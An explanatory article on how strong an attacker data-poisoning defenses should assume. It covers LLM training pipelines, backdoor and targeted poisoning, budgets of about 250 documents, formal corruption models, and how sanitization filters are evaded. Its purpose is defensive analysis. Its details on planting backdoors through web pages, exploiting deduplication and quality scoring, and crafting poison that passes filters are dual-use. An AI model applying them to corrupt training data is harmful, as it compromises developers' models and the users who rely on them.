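# How strong an attacker should a data-poisoning defense assume?

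## What a poisoning defense has to assume about its attacker

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a system that learned to recognize computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025). An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Developers of language models now take most of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

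A developer can filter the data before training, train in a way that limits the influence of any few examples, or inspect the finished model for signs of tampering. Each of these defenses depends on assumptions about the attacker. A filter tuned to catch ten thousand similar pages may let fifty varied ones through, and a proof that a training method withstands fifty bad examples does not cover sixty. A defender's assumptions about the attacker are called the attacker model, or threat model in the security literature. Assuming either too weak or too strong an attacker has practical drawbacks, and the right choice depends first on who can reach the data.

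### The training pipeline and who can reach it

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers build it in stages, and few publish the details. However, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every stage of a model family led by the Allen Institute for AI and released the data along with the models.

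The pipeline starts with 104 web-crawl snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These held 252.6 billion documents. Much of the remaining data came from scientific PDFs, public code repositories and Wikipedia. At this stage, anyone who runs a website, edits a wiki or uploads code can affect the data, and the developer knows almost none of these people.

The next stage is curation, in which developers extract, filter, deduplicate and rewrite raw data before training. Ettinger and colleagues removed spam sites, pages of unsuitable length, repetitive pages and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, and the team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

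An outsider cannot change these steps directly but can tailor text to them. A hundred identical copies of a poisoned page would be reduced to one, while a single page with a very high quality score could count several times. Outsiders also had a small, indirect influence on the scoring, because the classifier's training examples of good text included WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

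In pretraining, the model processes the curated text and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. Pretraining for the Olmo 3 models covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by shorter rounds of training on selected material. Someone who poisons data has normally finished before pretraining begins. Interfering with the training run is a different kind of attack, because it requires access to the developer's computers or code.

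Fine-tuning then turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on examples of requests and good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million such examples. Of these, 302,406 come from WildChat and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote.

Researchers disagree about how exposed this stage is. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat the data used after pretraining as "usually privately curated and safe". The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says that organizations typically rely on crowdsourcing and open-source contributions, which they struggle to vet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that outside contractors often supply the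 examples and that attackers could infiltrate them, but that the feasibility of this route has been studied less than that of web poisoning. The Olmo 3 figures show that at least one serious developer uses public contributions at this stage. Exposure is different for a company that writes all its examples in-house, so each developer has to base this part of the attacker model on its own list of suppliers.

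The last stage trains on human preferences. In the version NIST diagrams, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward answers the second model rates highly. Olmo 3 also trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers, about 150,000 in the recipe that *Alignment Pretraining* followed. Human raters, the firms that employ them and the users whose prompts are collected can all influence this data. They are far fewer than web authors, but each can control a larger share. One person could perhaps produce 0.1% of the 150,000 pairs, or 150 pairs, in a few days, whereas 0.1% of 5.9 trillion tokens is 5.9 billion tokens.

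### What poisoning is for

An attacker's purpose affects how likely the developer is to notice the poisoning. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall quality until it is of little use. The attack on spam filters did this by using poisoned training messages to teach the filter to block legitimate mail. NIST points out that developers usually find this kind of damage because it shows in the accuracy figures they already monitor.

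Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs. A malware detector might learn to let one particular malicious program through and still catch the others. Ordinary test sets are unlikely to contain that program.

A backdoor is a behavior planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a small patch in an image, as in the first published attack of this kind in 2017, or a phrase in a prompt. OWASP, a software-security organization, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in its list of risks, that a model's behavior may stay the same until the trigger appears, which makes a backdoor hard to test for. For example, the poisoned four-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 percent on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned one.

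These categories come from research on classifiers, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they fit text-generating models imperfectly. The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, for example, made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, which combines the hidden switch of a backdoor with the loss of service of an availability attack. For a language model, it is therefore safer to describe the unwanted behavior and the conditions under which it appears than to rely on a category name.

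### The parts of an attacker model

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. For poisoning, it helps to divide capabilities into access (which data the attacker can reach) and budget (how much data the attacker can corrupt). A web author may have wide access but a tiny budget, while a contractor may have access to one small dataset and control a tenth of it.

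The attacker in Hu and colleagues makes a convenient example because the paper spells out all four parts.

| Part | What it states | The attacker in Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The behavior the attacker wants | An AI agent runs the attacker's command when a trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, the data and the defenses | Nothing about the architecture, the data mixture or the training recipe |
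| Access | Which data the attacker can add or change | New text documents, at random positions in the pretraining data only |
| Budget | The most data the attacker can corrupt | 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens |

Security researchers tend to be most generous in what they assume the attacker knows. Many analyze a "white-box" attacker, who knows the training data, the model and its settings. NIST explains that the main purpose is to test a system against the worst case, and its definition also includes the adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the poison to get past it. Research on evasion, where the attacker alters the inputs of a finished model and leaves its training data alone, supports this practice. Researchers in that field repeatedly published defenses that had held against weak attackers but that stronger ones later broke, and one team circumvented 13 such defenses.

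However, one reason to assume a weaker attacker is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, makes this point in its summary of that work. A developer can apply a filter that did not exist when the attacker wrote the pages. This helps only while the attacker cannot guess the filter, and developers who publish their recipes lose some of that advantage.

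The sharpest criticism concerns the attacker's budget, meaning how much of the training data the attacker controls. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the attackers assumed in academic papers. They concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker", in part because poisoning papers assume control over implausibly large fractions of the training data. For example, they describe a company where an outsider can access 1 percent of the data, less than most published attacks needed. Some attacks do work with low budgets, so they did not conclude that companies could relax.

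The unit of the budget also matters. A small percentage becomes an enormous amount of text as datasets grow, so Anthropic calls the percentage assumption unrealistic. A document count doesn't grow with the dataset, and Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor. A defense should also state where in the pipeline the budget is counted. Five hundred web pages may become forty after curation, or a few hundred if some of those forty score well enough to be repeated.

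### Two ways to be wrong

A defender who overestimates the attacker may lose accuracy, use more computation, or throw out good data along with the suspect data, all to prevent attacks that nobody attempts. If the defender underestimates the attacker, they may train a compromised model and never find out, because a backdoored model can pass the usual tests. Since either mistake can do harm, assuming a stronger attacker isn't always better.

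An example with invented figures shows why that does not follow. A bank trains a filter for fraudulent messages on 10,000 labeled examples, of which 9,500 come from its own records and 500 from reports that customers sent in through a public form. Suppose 50 poisoned reports would make the filter pass any message containing a certain phrase.

If the bank assumes at most 10 hostile reports and picks a training method that withstands 10, an attacker who sends 50 succeeds. The filter scores as well as before on test messages, and the bank loses 2 million dollars before anyone understands why.

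That attack fails if the bank assumes all 500 reports could be hostile and discards them. But customers are often the first to see a new kind of fraud, and without their reports the filter misses an extra 300,000 dollars of it every year, even if no one attacks. Discarding the reports saves money only if the yearly chance of the attack exceeds 300,000 divided by 2 million, or 15 percent. At 5 percent, the bank accepts 300,000 dollars of extra fraud to avoid an expected loss of 100,000. At 30 percent, the expected loss is 600,000 dollars, so discarding the reports is clearly right.

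Grosse and colleagues reason that an attack happens only if its benefit exceeds its cost, and that a defense is worth having only if it costs less than the expected damage. In practice, the expected damage is hard to estimate because few organizations have any data on the probability of an attack.

The bank's strict policy also does nothing about an employee who can edit the 9,500 internal records, a gap the arithmetic doesn't show. The bank has assumed that the attacker has a very large poisoning budget in one part of the data and no access to another, so its attacker model is both too strong and too weak. Attackers can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, and a developer who spends the whole security budget on web filtering may have nothing left for checking contractors.

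A defense designed for an attacker who corrupts many examples does not always stop one who corrupts only a few. A mathematical guarantee against 500 corrupted examples also holds for 50, but many practical defenses have no such guarantee. They look for poisoned examples that stand out as a group, and NIST reports that they work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. If a developer tests such a filter only against massive poisoning, a reassuring result is weak evidence that it would catch a few dozen carefully crafted documents.

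### A developer with 260 billion tokens

The same choice looks different at the scale of a language model. A developer might train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on written examples and human preferences. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained was also this size and used the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers regard as an efficient use of a fixed amount of computation. This training run is modest by current standards. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion parameters but was trained on more than twenty times as much text.

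The developer's corpus contains roughly 300 million documents if they are about as long as those in the Olmo 3 web collection, which averaged a little over 800 tokens. Nobody can read that many, and the bank's remedy of discarding everything that strangers wrote would leave almost nothing to train on.

If the developer assumes the attacker budget in Hu and colleagues, 0.1 percent of the corpus, the attacker can poison 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. That is about 600 times as much text as a budget of 250 such documents, which is 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the corpus. Neither budget accounts for a contractor who writes a few hundred of the fine-tuning examples.

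## Formal models of corrupted data, from random errors to an unrestricted attacker

A budget of 250 or 155,000 documents does not determine which documents the attacker can change or whether the attacker sees the rest of the data first. Learning theorists specify both with corruption models, mathematical rules for which training examples may change and how. They wrote most of these rules for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, so the bank's fraud filter is a better first example than a language model.

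The clean process is the same in every model. An input x comes at random from a distribution D, and a correct rule c gives it the label c(x). After any corruption, the learner receives n labeled examples and produces a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a fresh, clean input from D. The usual standard of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires this error to stay below a chosen level ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

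### From random label errors to nasty noise

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the milder models with a coin toss for each example. Under random classification noise, the coin lands heads with probability η, the noise rate, and heads always reverses the label. The rate is the same for every example. It is below one half because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about c. An employee who presses the wrong key on one message in fifty, whatever the message, produces this noise with η = 0.02.

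Under Massart noise, each input x has its own probability η(x) of a reversed label, up to a bound below one half, and the label is still always reversed when the coin lands heads. The employee might misjudge 30 percent of borderline messages and 1 percent of obvious ones. In a related model, class-conditional noise, each true class has one rate. Either rate may exceed one half as long as the two add up to less than one.

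Both models describe benign noise, since nobody chooses the errors. Malicious label noise adds an attacker. The coin again has a single rate η, but heads now lets the attacker choose the label, and that choice may depend on earlier examples. Such an attacker can imitate Massart noise by flipping only some of the labels it controls. Diochnos points out that, at the same rate, data with malicious label noise generally contains fewer wrong labels than data with random noise, because the attacker leaves some labels correct. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's strength.

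The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. In this model, when an example's coin lands heads, the attacker can replace both its input and its label. The attacker knows the examples drawn so far but not the later ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, also define a strong version, in which the attacker sees the entire clean dataset and every coin flip before choosing the replacements. In both versions, the coin flips determine which examples the attacker can replace.

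Nasty noise removes that last restriction. The attacker sees the whole clean dataset, picks which examples to corrupt and replaces them with anything. In practice, this lets the attacker delete clean data. Blanc and colleagues describe a nasty attacker as one who first removes a share η of the data and then adds the same amount of corrupted data, whereas a malicious attacker can, roughly speaking, only add. The two definitions are otherwise close. In *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021), nasty noise becomes malicious noise when the attacker sees only one example at a time. Nasty noise is the worst-case model for labeled data because it allows every change within the attacker's budget.

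### Ten messages under five models

Suppose the bank has ten labeled messages. Messages 1 to 5 are genuine and 6 to 10 are fraud, with 8 to 10 being scams about a parcel held at customs. The attacker wants the filter to pass parcel scams. The noise rate is 0.4, far higher than is realistic, so that a few coins land heads even in a tiny dataset. They land heads at positions 4, 5, 6 and 10, as in an example from Diochnos. Massart noise requires a separate set of coins, which here reverse the labels of two borderline messages.

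| Model | What happens to the data | Parcel scams labeled fraud | Parcel scams labeled genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Random classification noise | The labels of 4, 5, 6 and 10 reverse | 2 | 1 |
| Massart noise | The labels of 4 and 6 reverse | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious label noise | The attacker reverses 10 and leaves 4, 5 and 6 alone | 2 | 1 |
| Malicious noise | The attacker replaces 4, 5, 6 and 10 with parcel scams labeled genuine | 2 | 4 |
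| Nasty noise, four changes | The attacker relabels 8, 9 and 10 and replaces 1 with a parcel scam labeled genuine | 0 | 4 |

The malicious attacker's examples outnumber the honest ones, but the attacker cannot change messages 8 and 9, so the training data still contain some evidence that parcel scams are fraud. The nasty attacker removes all of that evidence by choosing to corrupt all three parcel scams. Coin flips would select all three only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

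Diochnos counts only the last row as poisoning, using two tests to distinguish it from noise. The first is who selects the corrupted examples. Chance selects them under noise, and the attacker selects them under poisoning. The second is whether the attacker has a budget fixed in advance. A poisoner might start with exactly four changes, while an attacker under noise can change only the examples that chance selects, which in ten tosses could be one or seven. Malicious noise is therefore noise despite its name, although Diochnos classes a version with a preset budget as poisoning.

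Definitions of a nasty attacker differ in how many examples it can corrupt. In the definition that Blanc and colleagues use, the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, but the number of corruptions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Other definitions cap the number at ηn, where η is the corruption rate and n is the number of examples.

Whether the number of corrupted documents is capped or random matters little when the budget is large, but who selects them matters at every scale. If each of 300 million documents has a 0.1 percent chance of corruption, the expected number corrupted is 300,000, with a standard deviation of only about 550. If the expected number is 250, the standard deviation is about 16, and nearly half of all datasets contain more than 250 corrupted documents. A defense that provably withstands 250 of them therefore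 covers an attacker capped at that number but fails to cover the random one almost half the time.

### Agnostic learning and contaminated distributions

The models so far usually assume that the learner's family of rules contains the correct one. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best rule in its family. For example, if the best spam filter based on word counts errs on 3 percent of messages, an agnostic learner aims for an error rate slightly above 3 percent. Inputs and labels come from one joint distribution, which may contain wrong labels for any reason, including an attack.

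In the original definition of agnostic learning, the corruption is already part of the distribution before anyone draws a sample. An attacker who sees the sample and then picks which labels to change belongs to a separate model, nasty classification noise. This attacker can change a share η of the labels but not the inputs. In the ten-message dataset, the attacker would reverse the labels of 8, 9 and 10 and have one change left. Many papers explain agnostic learning with an attacker who changes labels, which, as *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) points out, mixes the two models.

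Agnostic learning in its original form also measures success differently. It compares the learner's rule with the joint distribution of examples and labels, including the wrong labels, so a filter that reproduces the attacker's labels can score well. An agnostic guarantee is therefore weaker protection than it sounds if the bank cares about the true labels.

Statisticians have parallel models for data that need not have labels, such as measurements whose average they want to estimate. In Huber contamination, each data point comes from the mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ, where P is the clean distribution and the attacker chooses Q. The attacker can add bad data but cannot selectively delete good data, so every kind of clean value still appears at 1 − η times its usual rate. Strong contamination, which is another name for nasty noise, lets the attacker inspect the sample and alter any share η of it,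 which covers both adding and deleting. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that strong contamination also caps the share of corrupted points, while Huber's model sets only their expected number.

In an intermediate model called oblivious contamination, the attacker must choose the corrupted points before seeing the sample, but those points can depend on one another. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) ranks it as stronger than Huber contamination, which requires the corrupted points to be independent. Allowing dependence matters when an attacker writes fifty pages that work only as a set.

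In another version of adding, the attacker sees the clean sample first. Blanc, Lange and colleagues say that security researchers commonly call this version "data poisoning". The attacker may add up to nη/(1 − η) points, which for ten messages and η = 0.4 is six after rounding down. Six invented parcel scams labeled genuine would then outnumber the three real ones labeled fraud. A purely subtractive attacker could instead remove up to four messages, including all three parcel scams, leaving the filter with no examples of them.

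### What makes one model stronger than another

At the same noise rate, each of these models is a special case of the next: random classification noise, Massart noise, malicious label noise, malicious noise and nasty noise. Some models don't fit into this order. An attacker who can change only labels but chooses which ones is neither stronger nor weaker than a malicious attacker, who can rewrite whole examples but only those selected by random coin flips. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) finds a similar case in regression, where labels are numbers. One of its models always leaves the inputs clean, yet is not a special case of Huber contamination, because the attacker can make some clean input-label pairs rarer than Huber's mixture permits.

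Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare many of these attackers by assigning a weight to each possible change. The average weight over the dataset may not exceed 1. Under nasty noise every change has weight 1/η, which is 2.5 when η = 0.4, so four changes to ten messages have a total weight of 10 and reach the limit exactly. For an attacker limited to labels, changing an input has infinite weight. The weights determine which changes the attacker can make, and whether the attacker sees the sample first is specified separately. According to *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022), if a nasty attacker has to commit beforehand, the corruption becomes a limited shift in the distribution that produces the data.

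Seeing the sample can make an attacker much stronger. Blanc, Lange and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether the number of heads in a long series of fair coin tosses is a multiple of 100. An attacker who must bias the coin beforehand can barely affect how often the answer is yes, but one who sees the tosses can get either answer by altering at most 50 of them.

Blanc and Valiant proved that a learner can remove almost all of this advantage by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it. This works for every set of prices, but the sample size in their proof grows with the fourth power of the original. For the bank's 10,000 examples, the fourth power alone is 10,000 trillion. Some tasks do need a substantially larger sample, but others may need far fewer examples than the proof requires. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try random subsampling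 anyway.

The theorem covers only what the attacker sees. It does not show that an attacker who can add data can do as much as one who can delete it. Whether the power to delete makes learning harder depends on the problem. Blanc, Huang and colleagues proved that, for efficient learners, this power makes little difference if the learner must handle every possible distribution of inputs, but can make a large difference if it must handle only one.

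### Annotators, web authors and known targets

Real contributors to training data rarely match a definition exactly. A careless annotator's mistakes are close to random classification noise if they are accidental slips, and to Massart noise if hard messages cause more of them. Massart noise doesn't fit an annotator with a consistent misunderstanding. Someone who believes that parcel notices are always genuine mislabels nearly every parcel scam, so the error rate for those messages is close to 1, well above the Massart bound of one half. The resulting data looks much like the work of the nasty attacker, even though the annotator intends no harm.

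Annotators who collude intend harm, and the right model depends on who assigns their work. Suppose that three people label each message, the majority decides, colluders supply 10 percent of all labels and everyone else answers correctly. If a computer assigns the messages at random, each message has a 2.8 percent chance of getting at least two colluders. Because the colluders control the labels on those messages but did not choose the messages, this is malicious label noise with a rate of 0.028. If annotators can pick messages from a shared list, the colluders can put exactly two people on each target and control 15 percent of the messages, more than five times as many.

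Diochnos's tests give conflicting answers for the first arrangement. A random process selects the messages, which points to noise, but a contract for a set number of labels is a budget, which points to poisoning. The tests classify the mechanism of corruption and provide little information about intent, so a bank that records a problem as noise should not conclude that nobody is behind it. The coin-toss models also assume an independent toss for each example. A supplier who delivers whole batches breaks that assumption. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies a variant in which the attacker corrupts entire tasks in a training sequence.

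A web author can add pages but cannot delete any, so nasty noise overstates this attacker's power. Huber contamination fits if the author writes without knowledge of the other data. The attacker in the agentic-backdoor study by Hu and colleagues is close to this case. An author who studies old Common Crawl snapshots knows more, so it is safer to assume that the attacker sees the sample before adding to it.

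Curation can give the author a limited power to delete clean data. When deduplication keeps only one of several near-identical pages, it may happen to keep the author's altered copy and discard the clean original. Someone who can edit a wiki can remove text directly, without relying on chance, so strong contamination is the better model for the pages that person can edit.

The last hard case is an attacker who knows which input the model will face. A fraudster might write one message, then submit false reports designed to get it through the filter. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) defines this as instance-targeted poisoning. The attacker first selects a distribution. A clean training sample and one correctly labeled target example are then drawn from it independently. The attacker sees both and can modify up to a share η of the sample. The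 learner trains on the result and succeeds only if it labels the target correctly.

This falls outside PAC learning, which assumes that the training data and the test example are independent. Here the attacker alters the training data based on the test example. Suppose the bank receives ten equally common kinds of message, and an attacker who corrupts 6 percent of the training data can reverse the majority label for any one kind. A nasty attacker has to pick one kind before the test message arrives, so the filter errs on 10 percent of messages. An attacker who knows the test message can always target its kind, so the filter errs every time, even though the share of corrupted data is the same.

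Chornomaz and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees the random choices a learner makes during training. They prove that seeing these choices need not help the attacker, because for any learner that does well against an attacker who can't see them, there is another learner that does at least as well against one who can.

### Why backdoors fit none of these models well

The rules for changing data can describe a backdoor attack. For example, an attacker who can only add examples could insert fraudulent messages that contain a trigger phrase and have the label "genuine". But PAC learning and the noise models built on it measure success by average error on clean inputs from D, which almost never contain the trigger, so this measure barely reflects the errors a backdoor causes.

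Suppose the trigger phrase appears in one ordinary message in a million. Getting every such message wrong adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to a filter's average error, so the filter can have a working backdoor and still meet a guarantee that its error stays below 1 percent. The bank could ask for an error below one in a million, but no learner can guarantee that in general once malicious noise reaches about the same rate.

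Instance-targeted poisoning doesn't cover backdoor attacks. It assumes an attacker who knows one ordinary test input and leaves it unchanged. A backdoor attacker doesn't need to know the future input, because they can add the trigger to any message later. Defining a successful backdoor requires measuring both how often the model errs on clean inputs, where the attacker wants nothing to look wrong, and how often it produces the attacker's intended output on inputs with the trigger.

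*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) builds a formal model of backdoor attacks on two-class problems and gives explicit conditions under which the attacker succeeds or fails. In this model, memorization capacity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable to backdoors. This capacity is roughly how much irrelevant data from outside the normal distribution a learner can memorize with arbitrary labels. A learner with spare capacity can fit both the clean messages and the trigger examples, so its accuracy on ordinary messages does not reveal the backdoor. Without that capacity, the learner could fit the trigger examples only by making mistakes on clean messages, which the bank might notice.

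Label-noise models have no direct counterpart in language-model pretraining, because the text has no separate labels to reverse, but Huber and strong contamination still apply with documents as the data points. In fine-tuning, the written answer takes the place of the label, but a request can have many acceptable answers, so there is no single correct rule c. A developer can still use a corruption model to describe which documents or answers an attacker may change, but must define the harmful behavior separately.

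## What fails when poisoning is treated as random noise

Honestly collected data contains plenty of wrong labels, and researchers have good methods for learning in spite of them. These methods may still fail against a small amount of poison, because most of them assume that errors occur independently of one another, and an attacker can put errors wherever they do the most damage.

### Why random errors mostly cancel out

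Suppose the bank is choosing among several candidate fraud filters. It cannot observe a filter's true error, e, only how often the filter disagrees with the labels. Under random classification noise, a share η of those labels is wrong. A filter can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is right and the filter is wrong, with probability (1 − η)e, or the label is wrong and the filter is right, with probability η(1 − e). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two possible labels. Adding the two cases gives:

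observed disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × e

Since η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, and a filter with a higher true error always has a higher expected disagreement. With η = 0.2, a filter that errs on 5 percent of messages disagrees with 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23 percent of the labels, and one that errs on 10 percent disagrees with 26 percent. The noise raises both figures well above the true error rates but keeps them in the same order, so the bank can use empirical risk minimization (ERM), which means picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Diochnos, who traces the formula to Angluin and Laird (1988), adds that a perfect rule would have an observed disagreement of exactly η. If the bank's candidates include such a rule, the lowest disagreement in a large sample is also an estimate of the noise rate.

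Noise does make learning more expensive. In the example, it shrinks the gap between the two filters from 5 percentage points to 3, and smaller gaps take more data to detect. For a finite set of H candidate rules that includes the correct one, ERM achieves an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε² (1 − 2η)²)

where η can be an upper bound if the exact rate is unknown. Sharper bounds exist, but this one shows how the cost grows. With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it gives these figures:

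| Noise rate | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9,800 |
| 0.2 | 27,000 |
| 0.4 | 244,000 |
| 0.49 | 24.4 million |

The same number of examples is also enough for ERM under malicious label noise, where an attacker chooses the labels at randomly selected positions. Suppose every selected label starts out wrong and the attacker corrects some of them. Each correction removes one disagreement from the correct rule's total and at most one from a bad rule's total, so the correct rule still has fewer disagreements. However, if the attacker can also rewrite the inputs at those positions, Diochnos shows that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is 4.8 percent for a target error of 5 percent.

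### Five hundred wrong labels in one place

Now suppose the bank has a million labeled messages, of which 800 are parcel scams. If 500 labels flip at random, the noise rate is 0.05 percent, and on average fewer than one flip lands on a parcel scam. The filter learns to block parcel scams just as it would without the flips.

An attacker who can choose the labels flips 500 of the 800 parcel-scam labels. The overall flip rate is still 0.05 percent, but most parcel scams are now labeled "genuine". A filter that passes every parcel scam disagrees with the 300 labels the attacker left alone, while the correct filter disagrees with the 500 flipped ones, so ERM picks the bad filter. If the same number of flips had been random, the formula above predicts that the bad filter would have disagreed with about 1,300 labels and the correct filter with only 500, so ERM would have picked the correct one.

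The bank is unlikely to notice the attack. The filter is wrong about every parcel scam, but its error over all messages is only 0.08 percent. If the bank relabels 1,000 random messages as a check, it will find none of the flipped labels 61 percent of the time, and a single one would look like an ordinary labeling mistake. Like a backdoor, the attack needs a model with spare capacity, in this case enough to treat parcel messages differently from other fraud, but large neural networks have plenty.

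In a more general example from Diochnos, the inputs are long strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label depends only on how many ones a string contains. The learner has to pick one label for each possible count, and ERM picks the majority label. The attacker selects enough counts to cover slightly more than a share ε of all strings and flips just over half of the labels for each. The learner then gets all of those strings wrong, so a budget slightly above ε/2 produces an error of at least ε. If the strings are about 1,600 digits long, flipping 6 percent of the labels is enough to push the error above 10 percent. With random noise, ERM could have kept the error to 10 percent at any noise rate below one half. Collecting more data does not help against the attacker, whose budget is a percentage of the data.

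Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes a group of extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. Presumably few legitimate pictures had that description, so a small number of coordinated tags could outnumber them.

### What the usual remedies assume

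The simplest remedy for noisy labels is loss correction, which adjusts the training objective for an assumed noise rate. In the most basic version, the bank solves the formula above for e. With an assumed noise rate of 0.05 percent, the estimated error is zero for the correct filter and minus 0.02 percent for the bad one. An error rate can't be negative, so a bank that knew its noise rate exactly would have reason to be suspicious. In practice it would have only an estimate, and could easily miss a discrepancy of 0.02 percentage points. The correction also makes the same adjustment to every filter, so the bad filter still ranks first.

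*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) tests a correction of this kind for support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The correction assumes that every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. The researchers flipped the labels of the most influential film reviews in a standard dataset and set the correction's assumed error rate to the actual poisoning rate. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the corrected SVM classified 85.2 percent of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.8 percent for an ordinary SVM. On a small synthetic dataset with 25 percent flipped, the figures were 69.3 and 71.7 percent. The correction didn't help in either case and may have done slight harm.

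Another remedy is to drop the examples with the highest loss, those the model fits worst. This makes sense when errors are scattered, because a lone wrong label contradicts the many correct examples that resemble it. But coordinated errors reinforce one another, so the model can learn them. Once the bank's filter has learned that parcel scams are genuine, the 300 correctly labeled scams have high loss, and the remedy would remove the remaining correct evidence.

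Poison can also have low loss because the model already tends to produce similar outputs. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a test on the language model Llama-7B with 10,000 training examples, 1 percent of them poisoned to induce refusals. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48 percent of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have. The paper attributes this to safety training, which had already taught the model to refuse, so the poisoned refusals did not have unusually high loss.

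Annotator voting relies on people making mistakes independently. If five annotators each independently mislabel 10 percent of messages, the majority label is wrong on only 0.9 percent. But if one person controls three of the five accounts, that person decides every label. The bank could give more weight to annotators who usually agree with the majority, but an attacker who answers honestly on everything except parcel scams would still earn an excellent record. Voting also fails when honest annotators share a misunderstanding.

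Outlier filtering, or data sanitization, removes examples that look unlike the rest. It relies on poison lying far from the clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out. It also usually relies on bad examples being isolated from one another, and attackers who knew this have evaded such filters.

### Filters that worked until someone attacked them

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five outlier filters. Two measured how far an example lies from the average of its class, and the others used its loss, its distance from its nearest neighbors, or how poorly it fits the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter discarded the most anomalous 5 percent of each class before training. The published attacks they tried all failed against these filters, so a developer who had tested only those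 attacks could have concluded that the filters worked.

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters. A filter based on nearest neighbors accepts a poisoned example if other poisoned examples surround it. Filters based on class averages are harder to evade this way, because a small amount of poison barely moves an average. For those, the researchers searched by computer for the most damaging examples that the filter would still accept. Adding 3 percent poison to a spam dataset, or roughly 120 messages, raised the test error from 3 to 24 percent. On film reviews, the error rose from 12 to 29 percent.

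They also found that more regularization, a penalty on complex models, could make the model more vulnerable, even though it reduces the effect of any single example and so looks like a safeguard. This happened because the model became less able to fit the few poisoned points.

These were linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Few real attackers know that much, so the error figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The weakness is more general, though. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) note in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker can craft poison that looks normal by whatever measure of anomaly a filter uses.

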